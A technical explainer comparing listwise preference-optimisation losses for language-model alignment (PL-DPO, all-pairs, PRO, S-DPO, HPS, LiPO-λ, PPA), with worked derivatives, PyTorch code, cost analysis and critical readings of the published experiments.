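At the start of training, when all the scores are zero, this condition is false and B rises. With B 0.7 ahead of C, B falls until A leads B by about 0.42, so the loss can keep pushing B down for a while after A and B are in the right order. The all-pairs loss also pushes B down in this example, but harder, with derivatives of −0.927 for A, 0.218 for B and 0.709 for C.

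The derivatives always sum to zero because adding the same number to every score changes no probability. The top answer's derivative always lies between −1 and 0, but the last answer's score is pushed down at every stage, so its derivative can reach nearly K − 1. This imbalance is already present at the start of training for a list of four answers.

| Place in the ranking | PL-DPO derivative | All-pairs derivative |
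|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.5 |

The all-pairs loss pushes the best and worst answers equally hard, but PL-DPO pushes the worst answer down harder than it pushes the best one up. The all-pairs derivatives also grow with the length of the list. With nine answers, the derivative for the top answer starts at −4 under the all-pairs loss and −0.89 under PL-DPO. Developers who compare the two losses at the same learning rate are therefore also comparing two step sizes, unless they average the all-pairs loss over the pairs.

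To update the network's weights, training multiplies each score's derivative by β and by the gradient of that answer's log-probability. B's coefficient in the example is only 0.01. The answers share the same weights, so raising A's log-probability can also raise B's if the two texts are similar. The log-probabilities therefore may not move exactly as the table suggests.

### Code and cost

The kth sum in the loss covers the answers from place k to the end of the list, so a single running total from the last answer back to the first gives every sum. The following code uses PyTorch functions and assumes that each row holds one list with the best answer first.

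```
def pl_dpo_loss(policy_logps, ref_logps, beta):
    # both inputs have shape (number of lists, K)
    g = beta * (policy_logps - ref_logps)
    tail = g.flip(1).logcumsumexp(1).flip(1)
    return (tail - g).sum(1).mean()
```

The third line of the function reverses each list, computes the cumulative log-sum-exp and reverses the result. Working with logarithms prevents overflow when scores are large. In the worked example, `tail` is (1.240, 0.803, −0.300). Subtracting the scores gives 1.040 and 0.403, the losses for the first two stages, and 0 for the last, where only one answer remains. If lists differ in length, developers have to pad the shorter ones and exclude the padding from both sums.

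Almost all the computation goes into computing the log-probabilities. A list of K answers needs K forward and K backward passes through the policy, plus K forward passes through the reference policy, so the computation grows in proportion to K if the answers are about equally long.

The all-pairs loss takes practically the same compute as the Plackett-Luce loss when the code processes each answer once and reuses its log-probability. The pairwise code that Rafailov and colleagues published allows this, because its inputs are one log-probability per answer and a separate list of which answers form each pair. In their film-review experiment, they sampled four answers for each of 25,000 prompts and made six pairs from each set. Code that treats the pairs as unrelated examples processes each of the K answers K − 1 times. OpenAI also avoided this repetition when it trained InstructGPT's reward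 model.

Memory is a tighter limit. The weights, the optimiser's state and the reference policy take the same space whatever K is, but training normally keeps the intermediate results for all K answers until the backward pass. It can't process the answers one by one, because the derivative of the loss with respect to each score depends on all the scores in the list. Developers can avoid storing all the intermediate results by running the policy twice. The first pass, without gradients, gives the scores needed to calculate the K derivatives. The training code then runs the policy on each answer separately, multiplies the answer's log-probability by β and the stored derivative, and adds the gradient of the result to a running total. The total is the same gradient as before, provided random features such as dropout don't change the scores between passes. This method stores the intermediate results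 of only one answer at a time, but the extra forward pass adds about a third to the policy's computation.

The reference log-probabilities take little storage because each answer needs just one number. A dataset of 60,000 prompts with four answers each needs 240,000 numbers, which take up less than one megabyte at four bytes per number. Once developers have computed the log-probabilities, they can remove the reference policy from memory.

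### Whole rankings or all pairs

Different losses make different assumptions about the same ranking. The all-pairs loss treats the pairs as if people had judged each one independently. The scores in the worked example show how this assumption affects the probability of every possible ranking.

| Ranking, best first | Plackett-Luce probability | Product of the three pairwise probabilities |
|---|---|---|
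| B, A, C | 0.269 | 0.229 |
| A, B, C | 0.236 | 0.187 |
| B, C, A | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| C, B, A | 0.118 | 0.069 |
| A, C, B | 0.117 | 0.093 |
| C, A, B | 0.097 | 0.056 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.773 |

The missing 0.227 is the probability of circular results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. These can arise from independent judgements but not from a ranking. The least probable Plackett-Luce ranking lists the answers from the lowest score to the highest. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves this for lists of any length.

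The all-pairs loss gives the correct probability for each pair taken alone, even though it gets the joint probabilities wrong. A comes before B in three of the rankings, whose Plackett-Luce probabilities add up to 0.450. The Bradley-Terry formula gives σ(0.2 − 0.4), also 0.450. With enough data, fitting every pair therefore leads to the same rewards as fitting the whole ranking.

*Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) showed that only some ways of splitting a ranking give consistent estimates, which approach the true values as data accumulates. Using only pairs of neighbouring answers does not. In the table, B and C are neighbours in four rankings. When they are neighbours, B beats C with probability 62.9%, compared with 66.8% across all rankings. A developer who kept only neighbouring pairs to save computation would therefore underestimate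 the difference between the two answers. Azari Soufiani and colleagues split rankings because their method then ran much faster than the classical algorithm. Speed is no reason to do so in language model training, where the network takes nearly all the time.

The main theoretical comparison of the two losses comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They study reward models, under four main assumptions:

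- Labellers' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model.
- The true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer.
- The features and the weights are bounded.
- K is a small constant, because people struggle to compare many items at once. (They cite a recommendation of no more than seven, while OpenAI's labellers ranked up to nine.)

Under these conditions, both methods recover the weights as the number of lists n grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the full-ranking estimate is at most

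C · √[ K⁴ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ]

apart from a regularisation term. C is a constant, and γ shrinks quickly as the range of possible rewards widens. The bound for all pairs has the same form without K⁴ and with a different γ. Read literally, this would favour the all-pairs loss, but Zhu and colleagues think that the K⁴ probably reflects a loose proof.

For large samples, however, their result favours the full-ranking estimate. The errors of both estimates shrink like 1/√n and approach a normal distribution, but the full-ranking estimate has the smaller variance. It maximises the true likelihood, and its limiting variance is the inverse of the Fisher information, the standard benchmark for efficiency. The all-pairs method maximises a product that isn't the true likelihood, which adds variance. In simulations with three features, lists of four or nine answers and between 10 and 500 samples,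 Zhu and colleagues found that both errors fell as the number of samples increased. The full-ranking error was smaller, and its advantage was larger with nine answers than with four.

The size of the advantage has an exact formula when all the answers are in truth equally good. The all-pairs variance divided by the full-ranking variance is then

4(K + 1)(K − H_K) / [3K(K − 1)], where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

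The ratio is 1 for two answers, where the two losses are identical, and rises to 1.04 for three, 1.06 for four and 1.14 for nine. It stays below 4/3 even for very long lists. The all-pairs loss would need about 6% more lists of four, or 14% more lists of nine, to reach the same accuracy. The saving matters when human rankings are expensive, but differences in learning rate or training length could hide it in an experiment.

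These results extend to PL-DPO when the policy is log-linear, meaning that an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features minus a constant for the prompt. The implicit reward is also a weighted sum of those features, up to a constant that cancels within each list, so PL-DPO solves the same estimation problem as training the reward model. Wu and colleagues show that the loss is also convex for such policies, which rules out poor local minima. Training a full language model also changes its features, and neither result covers that case. Zhu and colleagues note the same limitation for InstructGPT's reward model, since their theory corresponds to training only its last layer.

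Accurate estimation also doesn't guarantee a good policy. The error bounds weight each feature by how much it varies between the answers that people compared. If all the compared answers are equally polite, for example, the value of politeness can't be estimated from the rankings. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which the policy that picks the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. A pessimistic policy, which scores each answer by the low end of its plausible rewards, avoids this failure. Zhu and colleagues think the penalty for leaving the reference policy in RLHF serves a similar purpose. Using whole rankings doesn't remove the problem, because pairs are a special case of lists.

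The assumption that all prompts share a few weights also matters because, without it, there may be no finite set of best-fitting scores. Hunter shows that pairwise data has such a set if, however one divides the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. A list that a labeller has ranked only once can't meet this condition. If the labeller ranks A above B and B above C, raising A's score or lowering C's always makes the ranking more probable. If the policy could set the probabilities for each prompt separately, the PL-DPO loss would keep falling towards zero as the scores moved apart without limit. In a real network, the scores stay finite because prompts share weights and training stops, so the length of training matters for ranked lists just as it does for pairs.

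## PRO, S-DPO and other losses that set one answer against many

PL-DPO scores each answer by its log-ratio to the reference policy and models the whole ranking. Other methods also compare one answer with a list of worse ones, but they score the answers differently, ignore part of the ranking or select which worse answers to train on. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRO, an early method of this kind developed independently of DPO.

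### How PRO differs from PL-DPO

PRO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token under the policy:

sₖ = (1/|yₖ|) · log π_θ(yₖ | x)

where |yₖ| is the number of tokens in the answer. It applies the Plackett-Luce formula to these scores and adds the ordinary supervised loss on the best answer:

L_PRO = E[ Σₖ ( log Σ_{j ≥ k} exp(sⱼ) − sₖ ) − α log π_θ(y₁ | x) ]

The number α sets the weight of the supervised loss. (Song and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

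Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, name PRO and DPO as examples of "the PL loss". Both use the same sequence of softmax choices, but their scores can rank the same answers in opposite orders.

| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | PRO score | PL-DPO score at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | −8 | −0.80 | 0.2 |
| B | 40 | −60 | −50 | −1.25 | 1.0 |

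PRO ranks A first because A's tokens are more probable on average. PL-DPO ranks B first because B's log-probability has risen further from its value under the reference model. If the labeller preferred A, the ranking part of PRO's loss is 0.49, while PL-DPO's loss is 1.17.

The two scores are equivalent only if the reference policy gives every token the same probability and the log-ratio is divided by the answer's length. With a vocabulary of size V, the length-averaged log-ratio is then sₖ + log V, and the constant log V cancels in the softmax. PRO's ranking loss is therefore PL-DPO with a uniform reference and β = 1/|yₖ|. Answers of different lengths have different values of β, so the β log Z(x) terms no longer cancel and the loss no longer follows from the KL-penalised objective. SimPO, a later loss for pairs, also uses a length-averaged score without a reference policy.

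With no reference policy to hold the model in place, PRO relies on the supervised loss to keep its text fluent. It also uses a reward model to adjust the strength of each comparison. At stage k, PRO divides the score of a worse answer j by a temperature

T = 1 / (r(x, yₖ) − r(x, yⱼ))

which amounts to multiplying the score by the reward gap. It multiplies the score of the chosen answer by the largest gap at that stage. Song and colleagues intended this to penalise much worse answers heavily and near-ties lightly.

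The formula does this only for small gaps. PRO's scores are negative, so a large multiplier also shrinks an answer's share of the softmax. Within one stage, the downward push on a worse answer with score s and reward gap Δ is proportional to Δ · exp(sΔ), which peaks at Δ = −1/s. At a score of −1, this expression is 0.30 for an answer 0.5 reward points behind and 0.15 for one 3 points behind, so the closer answer is pushed down twice as hard.

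### PRO's results on LLaMA-7B

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 161,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. To make lists of three, they added an answer from either Alpaca-7B or ChatGPT and ranked each list with a reward model. The table gives the overall scores that a reward model assigned to the trained models' answers.

| Method | Two answers | Three, one from Alpaca | Three, one from ChatGPT |
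|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |
| PRO, first stage only | Same loss | 58.11 | 67.75 |
| PRO without temperatures | 55.04 | 58.40 | 68.40 |
| PRO without supervised loss | 53.25 | 59.71 | 67.84 |
| PRO without either | 46.17 | 32.33 | 43.16 |

PRO scored higher than DPO in two of the three settings, so its lead was less consistent than described in the caption to the original results. On the two-answer data, RLHF with PPO scored 48.93, barely above supervised fine-tuning at 48.83. PRO's lead over such a weak baseline is little evidence of how it would compare with well-tuned PPO. The results are also from 2023, on a model that is now several generations old.

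Removing either the supervised loss or the temperatures has little effect on the reward score, but removing both ruins the model. Removing the supervised loss has a larger effect on the text itself. On the two-answer data, it lowered the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, from 21.54 to 9.85. Song and colleagues think both parts stop training from over-penalising answers nearly as good as the best one.

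Keeping only the first stage of the ranking lowered the score by 0.61 points with Alpaca's answers and 0.22 with ChatGPT's. Song and colleagues take this as support for using the full ranking. But removing the temperatures or the supervised loss alone changed the score by similarly small amounts, and sometimes raised it.

Song and colleagues then extended the lists to five answers. Longer lists generally helped, but the gain depended on which model wrote the extra answers. One answer from Alpaca brought most of the available benefit, while each further answer from ChatGPT kept improving the results. Variety also helped, since adding one answer from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker OpenAI model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca.

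These experiments don't isolate the effect of list length. When ChatGPT writes the best answer in a list, PRO's supervised loss also trains the model to imitate that answer, and DPO gained more than 11 points from the same data. PRO's lead of 4.14 points over supervised training on the highest-scoring answer is better evidence that the worse answers helped.

Adding answers sampled from the model itself lowered the reward score by about one point on both the two-answer and Alpaca data, but raised it from 67.97 to 68.36 on the ChatGPT data.

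Song and colleagues also compared PRO with RRHF, another 2023 method, which they describe as a sum of pairwise ranking losses over the list. PRO scored 3.1 points higher on the two-answer data. Their argument that pairwise losses miss global differences in long rankings cannot explain that gap, because a list of two has only one pair.

Human judges favoured PRO less strongly than GPT-4 did. Song and colleagues compared the preferred answers in the dataset with answers from the PRO model trained on pairs. GPT-4 chose PRO's answer in 55% of cases and the dataset's in 41%. People called 56% of the comparisons a tie and split the rest almost evenly, 22.5% to 21.25%.

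### Keeping only the winner

In many datasets the best answer is known but the order of the others is not. The Plackett-Luce model handles this case exactly, by adding up the probabilities of every ranking that puts the winner first. All these rankings share the same first factor, and what remains is the total probability of all possible orders of the losers, which is one. With g_w as the winner's score, this leaves

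P(w is best | x) = exp(g_w) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ)

The sum includes the winner and all the losers. The list of three in the previous section shows the same thing with numbers. The rankings A, B, C and A, C, B had probabilities of 0.236 and 0.117, which add up to the first-stage probability of 0.354, apart from rounding. Taking the negative logarithm gives the one-winner loss:

L_one = E[ log Σⱼ exp(gⱼ) − g_w ]

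This loss is the same as pairwise DPO when there is only one loser. When there are several, its derivative with respect to each loser's score is that loser's softmax probability, so training pushes every loser's score down.

The same loss is common in contrastive learning, where a model learns to match an item with its true partner among false ones. InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss, applies a softmax to similarity scores divided by a temperature t. *STAIF* gets the one-winner loss from InfoNCE by using the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) as the similarity and setting β = 1/t.

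*STAIF* uses this equivalence to argue for using more losing answers. Minimising InfoNCE raises a lower bound on the mutual information between a prompt and its correct answer, and adding losing answers can tighten that bound. However, the standard proof requires the losing answers to be drawn independently of the prompt. In preference data they are usually attempts to answer the same prompt, so the bound doesn't carry over directly, although the formulas are still equivalent.

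### S-DPO for recommendations

Recommendation fits the one-winner loss well, because a system usually knows what a user chose but not how the user would have ranked everything else. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, used the loss for this task under the name S-DPO. They write it as

L_S-DPO = −E[ log σ( −log Σ_l exp(g_l − g_w) ) ]

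where the sum covers only the losers. This equals the one-winner loss above.

The prompt lists the titles a user has watched, read or listened to, along with a set of candidates. The model must name the title the user chose next. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the correct titles, then trained it with S-DPO against randomly sampled titles. The datasets were MovieLens (943 user histories), Goodreads (6,031) and LastFM (1,220). At test time the candidates were the correct title and 20 others that the user had not interacted with.

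S-DPO chose the correct title in 66.3% of cases on LastFM, 52.6% on MovieLens and 66.1% on Goodreads. LLaRA, the best of the earlier methods tested, reached 45.1%, 47.4% and 52.9%. A separate comparison with pairwise DPO shows that most of this lead doesn't come from comparing several losers at once.

| Training | LastFM | MovieLens | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise DPO, one loser | 63.4% | 49.5% | 63.8% |
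| Pairwise DPO, three losers | 64.1% | 49.5% | 66.3% |
| S-DPO, three losers | 64.8% | 52.6% | 66.6% |

Pairwise DPO with one loser already beat LLaRA on all three datasets. S-DPO scored less than a point higher than pairwise DPO with the same number of losers on LastFM and Goodreads. Its three-point gain on MovieLens reflects a difference of only three users, since Chen and colleagues tested on a tenth of the 943 histories and the two percentages correspond to 50 and 47 correct answers out of 95.

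Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on LastFM kept improving as they increased the number of losers from 1 to 15. They also repeated the experiment on LastFM and MovieLens with Llama 1, Mistral and Pythia models. S-DPO with eight losers beat pairwise DPO in all six cases, and it beat supervised fine-tuning in five. The exception was Mistral on LastFM, where fine-tuning alone reached 78.3%, S-DPO 78.2% and pairwise DPO 74.2%.

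Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to "hard negatives", losers that the model is likely to choose by mistake. The one-winner gradient divides its downward push among the losers in proportion to exp(g_l), so the highest-scoring loser is pushed down most. But the score measures how far a title's probability has risen since the start of training, not how probable the title is. The two measures agree only if the reference policy gives all titles about the same probability, and Chen and colleagues' reference had already learned to recommend.

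They also report that S-DPO needs less computation than training on separate pairs. But pairwise code that reuses log-probabilities saves the same computation, as it does with the all-pairs loss.

The best β was much larger than in chat training. Chen and colleagues settled on β = 1. At β = 0.1, the model often failed to give a valid title. This may be because titles are only a few tokens long, so reaching a given log-ratio requires changing each token's probability much more than in a long answer.

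### Choosing which losers to emphasise

Randomly chosen losing answers are easy to collect, but many are so obviously wrong that the model learns little from them. Hard Preference Sampling (HPS), from Zou and colleagues, concentrates on the losing answers closest in quality to the winner, as scored by a separate reward model.

Their main argument for the one-winner loss is about safety. If only the best answer in a list is harmless, a full-ranking loss still trains the model to prefer the harmful second answer to the even worse third one. The derivatives at the start of training on a list of four answers support this objection.

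| Place in the ranking | PL-DPO derivative | One-winner derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.25 |

A negative derivative means training raises the score. PL-DPO therefore initially makes the second answer more likely, while the one-winner loss lowers the scores of all three losers equally.

HPS then replaces the equal treatment of losers with a weight q for each one:

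q(y_l) = exp(γ r(x, y_l)) / Σ_m exp(γ r(x, y_m))

Here r is the reward model's score, and the sum covers all the losers. With γ = 5 and two losers that score 0.5 and 0.1, the better one gets 88% of the weight. To save computation, HPS samples one loser at each step with these probabilities. Zou and colleagues raised γ from −5 to 5 during training, so training started with the worst answers and moved to the hardest ones later.

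The HPS experiments used a Llama 3 8B model with HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, after 100 extra answers were generated for each prompt. These are the results on HH-RLHF with DPO's implicit reward.

| Loss | Training time (GPU-hours) | Reward-model score | Margin | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.425 | – | 3.63 |
| Full ranking | 168 | 0.430 | −0.80 | 3.69 |
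| Pairwise | 63 | 0.431 | 0.35 | 3.82 |
| HPS | 64 | 0.430 | 2.72 | 3.93 |

Twenty people rated answers to 30 prompts from both datasets. Their ratings favour HPS, but its lead over pairwise DPO is only 0.11 points. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, HPS beat pairwise DPO in 59% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and lost in 14%. The reward-model scores barely differ.

Zou and colleagues rely mainly on the margin, which is the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. They read a higher margin as a sign of less harmful output. But the margin measures only how training changed the probabilities of two given texts, not what the model writes when it answers freely. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the HPS model trained on that dataset had a margin of −5.36, while the one trained on HH-RLHF had a margin of 5.73. Since the model trained on the relevant data scored so much worse, the margin is weak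 evidence of safety.

*STAIF* trains models to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a topic, a length and a tone. For each instruction, a language model writes one answer that meets all the requirements and three that fail on the subjective ones. The first of these three ignores half of the subjective requirements, the second ignores all of them, and the third contradicts them. The one-winner loss then treats the three as unranked losers. In a second stage, reinforcement learning trains the model on requirements that a program can check.

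The following results are from the first stage alone. They are the share of prompts in two benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench, for which the model met every requirement under strict scoring.

| Model | Losers | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | One | 76.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three | 79.4% | 38.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B | One | 76.5% | 31.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Three | 80.1% | 35.0% |

After the second stage, training with three losers still scored two to three points higher than training with one. Each result comes from a single run. *STAIF* also used IFEval to choose which version of the model to keep, so the IFBench gains are more reliable. The experiment shows that extra losers helped, but not that the one-winner loss is the best way to use them. Testing that would require training pairwise DPO on the same three losers, as Chen and colleagues did.

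### What the order among the losers is worth

If the data records only the winner, the one-winner loss is the correct likelihood under the Plackett-Luce model, and using a full-ranking loss would require inventing an order for the losers. When a reliable ranking is available, the one-winner loss wastes the information about how the losers compare. In the earlier example with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the labeller ranked B above C. One full step on the PL-DPO loss widened B's lead over C from 0.70 to 1.15. The same step on the one-winner loss narrows it to 0.48, because B is the higher-scoring loser and its score is lowered more than C's.

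With enough data, the one-winner loss still recovers the correct rewards, since better answers win more often, but it needs many more lists. When all K answers are in truth equally good, the variance of its estimates divided by that of the full-ranking estimates is

K(K − H_K) / (K − 1), where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

The ratio is 1.75 for lists of three, 2.6 for lists of four and 6.9 for lists of nine. By comparison, the all-pairs loss needs only 14% more lists of nine than the full-ranking loss.

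Zou and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that HPS learns from less data. They infer this from error bounds that grow like n/√m for HPS and n²/√m for the full ranking, where n is the number of answers in each list and m is the number of prompts. But these are upper limits, so they don't show that the full ranking has a larger error. The bound by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao has the same n² factor, written as K⁴ under the square root, and they thought it probably reflected a loose proof.

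The variance calculation assumes that labellers' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model at every stage. If people choose the best answer carefully but order the rest almost at random, the later stages add mostly noise. Developers can then keep only the loss terms for the stages they trust. For example, if a labeller picks the best two of nine answers in order, the first two terms of the PL-DPO loss give the exact likelihood of those choices, just as the first term alone does for the top choice.

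## Losses that weight each pair by its place in the list

The all-pairs loss counts every pair in a ranking equally, and PL-DPO uses only the order of the answers. In search results, a mistake at the top matters more than one at the bottom, and some documents are far more relevant than others. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, took losses from learning to rank, the field that studies such rankings, and applied them to language models. Their own loss, LiPO-λ, compares the same pairs as the all-pairs loss but weights each pair by the difference in quality between the two answers and by their places in the list.

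### Alignment as learning to rank

A learning-to-rank model scores each document in a list for a given query, and training compares these scores with relevance labels. LiPO treats the prompt as the query, the answers as the documents, and the implicit rewards as the scores s. Each answer has a label ψ between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

Several preference methods then turn out to use losses that search researchers already knew.

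| Loss | Formula for one prompt | Preference method |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | Σₖ (ψₖ − sₖ)² | – |
| Pairwise logistic | Σ −log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) over pairs with ψᵢ > ψⱼ | All-pairs loss |
| Pairwise hinge | Σ max(0, 1 − (sᵢ − sⱼ)) over the same pairs | SLiC, in a version with a reference policy |
| List-MLE | −log of the Plackett-Luce probability of the order | PL-DPO |
| Softmax | −Σₖ (ψₖ/Σⱼψⱼ) · log(exp(sₖ)/Σⱼexp(sⱼ)) | NCE |

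The hinge loss for a pair is zero once the better answer's score is at least 1 higher. The softmax loss becomes the one-winner loss if the winner's label is 1 and all the others are 0. With graded labels, the softmax loss is lowest when exp(s) is proportional to the label, so for labels of 0.9 and 0.5 it stops widening the gap between the scores at log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59.

Liu and colleagues also list PRO under list-MLE, but PRO uses a different score. Their list-MLE experiments use the implicit reward, so they test PL-DPO.

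They object to PL-DPO mainly because it discards the label values. It treats lists labelled (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49) the same, although the order hardly matters in the second list. The all-pairs loss has the same weakness.

The objection is strongest when developers sort answers by a reward model's scores. If people ranked three nearly equal answers many times, the order would vary, and a Plackett-Luce model fitted to those rankings would assign the answers similar rewards. Sorting by score gives the same order every time, so the order doesn't show how close the answers are.

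### The LiPO-λ loss

LiPO-λ adds a weight Δ to each term of the all-pairs loss:

L = E[ Σ Δᵢⱼ · log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))) ], over pairs with ψᵢ > ψⱼ

Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/D(τᵢ) − 1/D(τⱼ)|

The gain G = 2^ψ − 1 measures an answer's quality. The discount D(τ) = log(1 + τ) depends on the answer's position τ in the list sorted by the policy's current scores. If every weight were 1, the loss would be the all-pairs loss.

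In the earlier list, answers A, B and C have scores of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3. If their labels are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their gains are 0.866, 0.414 and 0.072. B ranks first by score, A second and C third, so 1/D is 0.910 for A, 1.443 for B and 0.721 for C.

| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in 1/D | Weight | All-pairs loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.452 | 0.532 | 0.241 | 0.798 | 0.192 |
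| A over C | 0.794 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.474 | 0.071 |
| B over C | 0.342 | 0.721 | 0.247 | 0.403 | 0.100 |

The total loss is 0.363. A and C differ most in quality, but their pair has the smallest weight because they are in neighbouring places. B and C have the largest weight, even though they are already in the right order, because B is at the top of the list and C at the bottom. The wrongly ordered pair, A and B, still has the largest gradient. Multiplying each pair's weight by the derivative of its loss gives 0.132 for A and B, 0.082 for B and C, and 0.057 for A and C.

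With labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the three weights would be 0.005, 0.004 and 0.007. With labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, they would be 42 to 58 times as large, so near-ties have very little influence on training. Position also affects the weights. In a list of eight, swapping the top two answers changes 1/D about 21 times as much as swapping the bottom two.

The weights come from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure of ranking quality that adds up G/D over the list. A pair's weight is how much DCG would change if its two answers swapped places. In the example, DCG is 1.438 for the policy's order and 1.678 for the correct order. The difference, 0.241, is the weight of the pair A and B.

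The weights have a theoretical drawback. Unlike the all-pairs loss and PL-DPO, LiPO-λ is designed to order responses well rather than to recover their true rewards, so the gaps between its scores need not match the gaps between rewards.

### The LiPO experiments

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The fine-tuned model wrote eight answers to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair of answers, and each answer's label was its average probability of winning. The researchers then applied every loss to the same lists, with β = 0.05.

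The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the target text in the dataset, with 95% confidence intervals. The judges were the reward model that supplied the labels and PaLM 2, another Google language model.

| Loss | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | HH, reward model | HH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 49.43 ± 1.18 | 39.94 ± 1.22 | 57.55 ± 1.22 | 21.97 ± 0.85 |
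| Softmax | 75.40 ± 0.98 | 58.60 ± 1.22 | 73.21 ± 1.07 | 28.87 ± 0.95 |
| Hinge | 87.23 ± 0.78 | 67.16 ± 1.15 | 89.68 ± 0.72 | 42.07 ± 1.01 |
| All pairs | 88.52 ± 0.74 | 67.09 ± 1.17 | 91.11 ± 0.66 | 44.80 ± 1.00 |
| PL-DPO | 88.27 ± 0.76 | 67.13 ± 1.08 | 90.61 ± 0.72 | 43.25 ± 1.02 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60 ± 0.65 | 68.26 ± 1.05 | 92.60 ± 0.62 | 47.90 ± 0.98 |

The reward model's scores also determined which checkpoint of each run was kept, so PaLM 2 is the more independent judge. With PaLM 2 as judge, LiPO-λ scored 3.1 points higher than the all-pairs loss on HH, but only 1.2 points higher on TL;DR, where the intervals overlap. The intervals for PL-DPO and the all-pairs loss overlap in every column.

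The squared-error loss did worst. It pulls every score towards a label that is never negative, so it starts by making bad answers more likely along with good ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the softmax loss's weak results to the labels. The softmax loss works best when most labels are zero, as with clicks on search results, but here all eight answers were plausible.

They then varied the length of the lists on TL;DR. Most of the losses worked better with more than two answers per list, but only LiPO-λ kept improving steadily up to eight. In another test, they replaced either the gain or the discount in the weight with a constant. The full weight worked best on both datasets.

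LiPO-λ's advantage was less clear with an 11-billion-parameter policy. On TL;DR, PaLM 2 scored it at 83.79%, against 82.38% for the all-pairs loss and 81.96% for PL-DPO. On HH the figures were 69.81%, 68.81% and 68.84%, in the same order. The margins of error were about 0.9 points, so LiPO-λ's interval overlaps that of the all-pairs loss on both datasets.

Human raters compared the three models' answers side by side and could also state no preference. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they chose each model, with its average quality rating out of five in brackets.

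| Loss | T5-large, TL;DR | T5-large, HH | 11B model, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 19% (3.63) | 20% (3.66) | 25% (3.86) |
| PL-DPO | 16% (3.67) | 20% (3.66) | 19% (3.81) |
| LiPO-λ | 40% (3.80) | 27% (3.72) | 27% (3.90) |

On TL;DR, LiPO-λ's lead over all pairs fell from 21 points with the small model to 2 with the large one.

One experiment used human rankings directly, with 2,600 training prompts from the OpenAssistant dataset and three ranked answers to each. LiPO-λ scored 27.10%, all pairs 25.48% and PL-DPO 23.54%. With only 155 test prompts, LiPO-λ's lead over all pairs is two and a half prompts, counting a tie as half. Liu and colleagues computed the labels from the ranks, so every list of three has the same labels (0.83, 0.50 and 0.17), and label values can't explain even this small lead.

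### Training on a smooth version of NDCG

LiPO-λ uses DCG to choose its weights. Other methods train directly on normalised DCG (NDCG), which is DCG divided by the highest value any order of the list could reach. In the worked example, NDCG is 1.438/1.678 = 0.857, and the correct order would score 1.

Gradient descent can't maximise NDCG directly. The metric changes only when two answers swap places, so small changes in the scores usually have no effect on it. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, use a smooth substitute called NeuralNDCG. Their method, PPA, replaces the sorted list with a table of weights for each answer in each place. The row for place i is a softmax over

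((K + 1 − 2i) · sⱼ − Σₘ |sⱼ − sₘ|) / T

where j runs over the answers and T is a temperature. At T = 1, the worked example gives these weights.

| Place | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.409 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| Second | 0.412 | 0.338 | 0.250 |
| Third | 0.313 | 0.172 | 0.516 |

B has the largest weight for first place, A for second and C for third, which matches the order of the scores. Each row adds up to 1, but A's column adds up to 1.13 and C's to 0.86, so A would count for more than one place. PPA corrects this by rescaling the columns and rows in turn until each adds up to 1. It then computes the average gain in each place, applies the discounts and divides by the maximum. The result is 0.87, close to the true NDCG of 0.857, whereas without the rescaling it would be 0.93.

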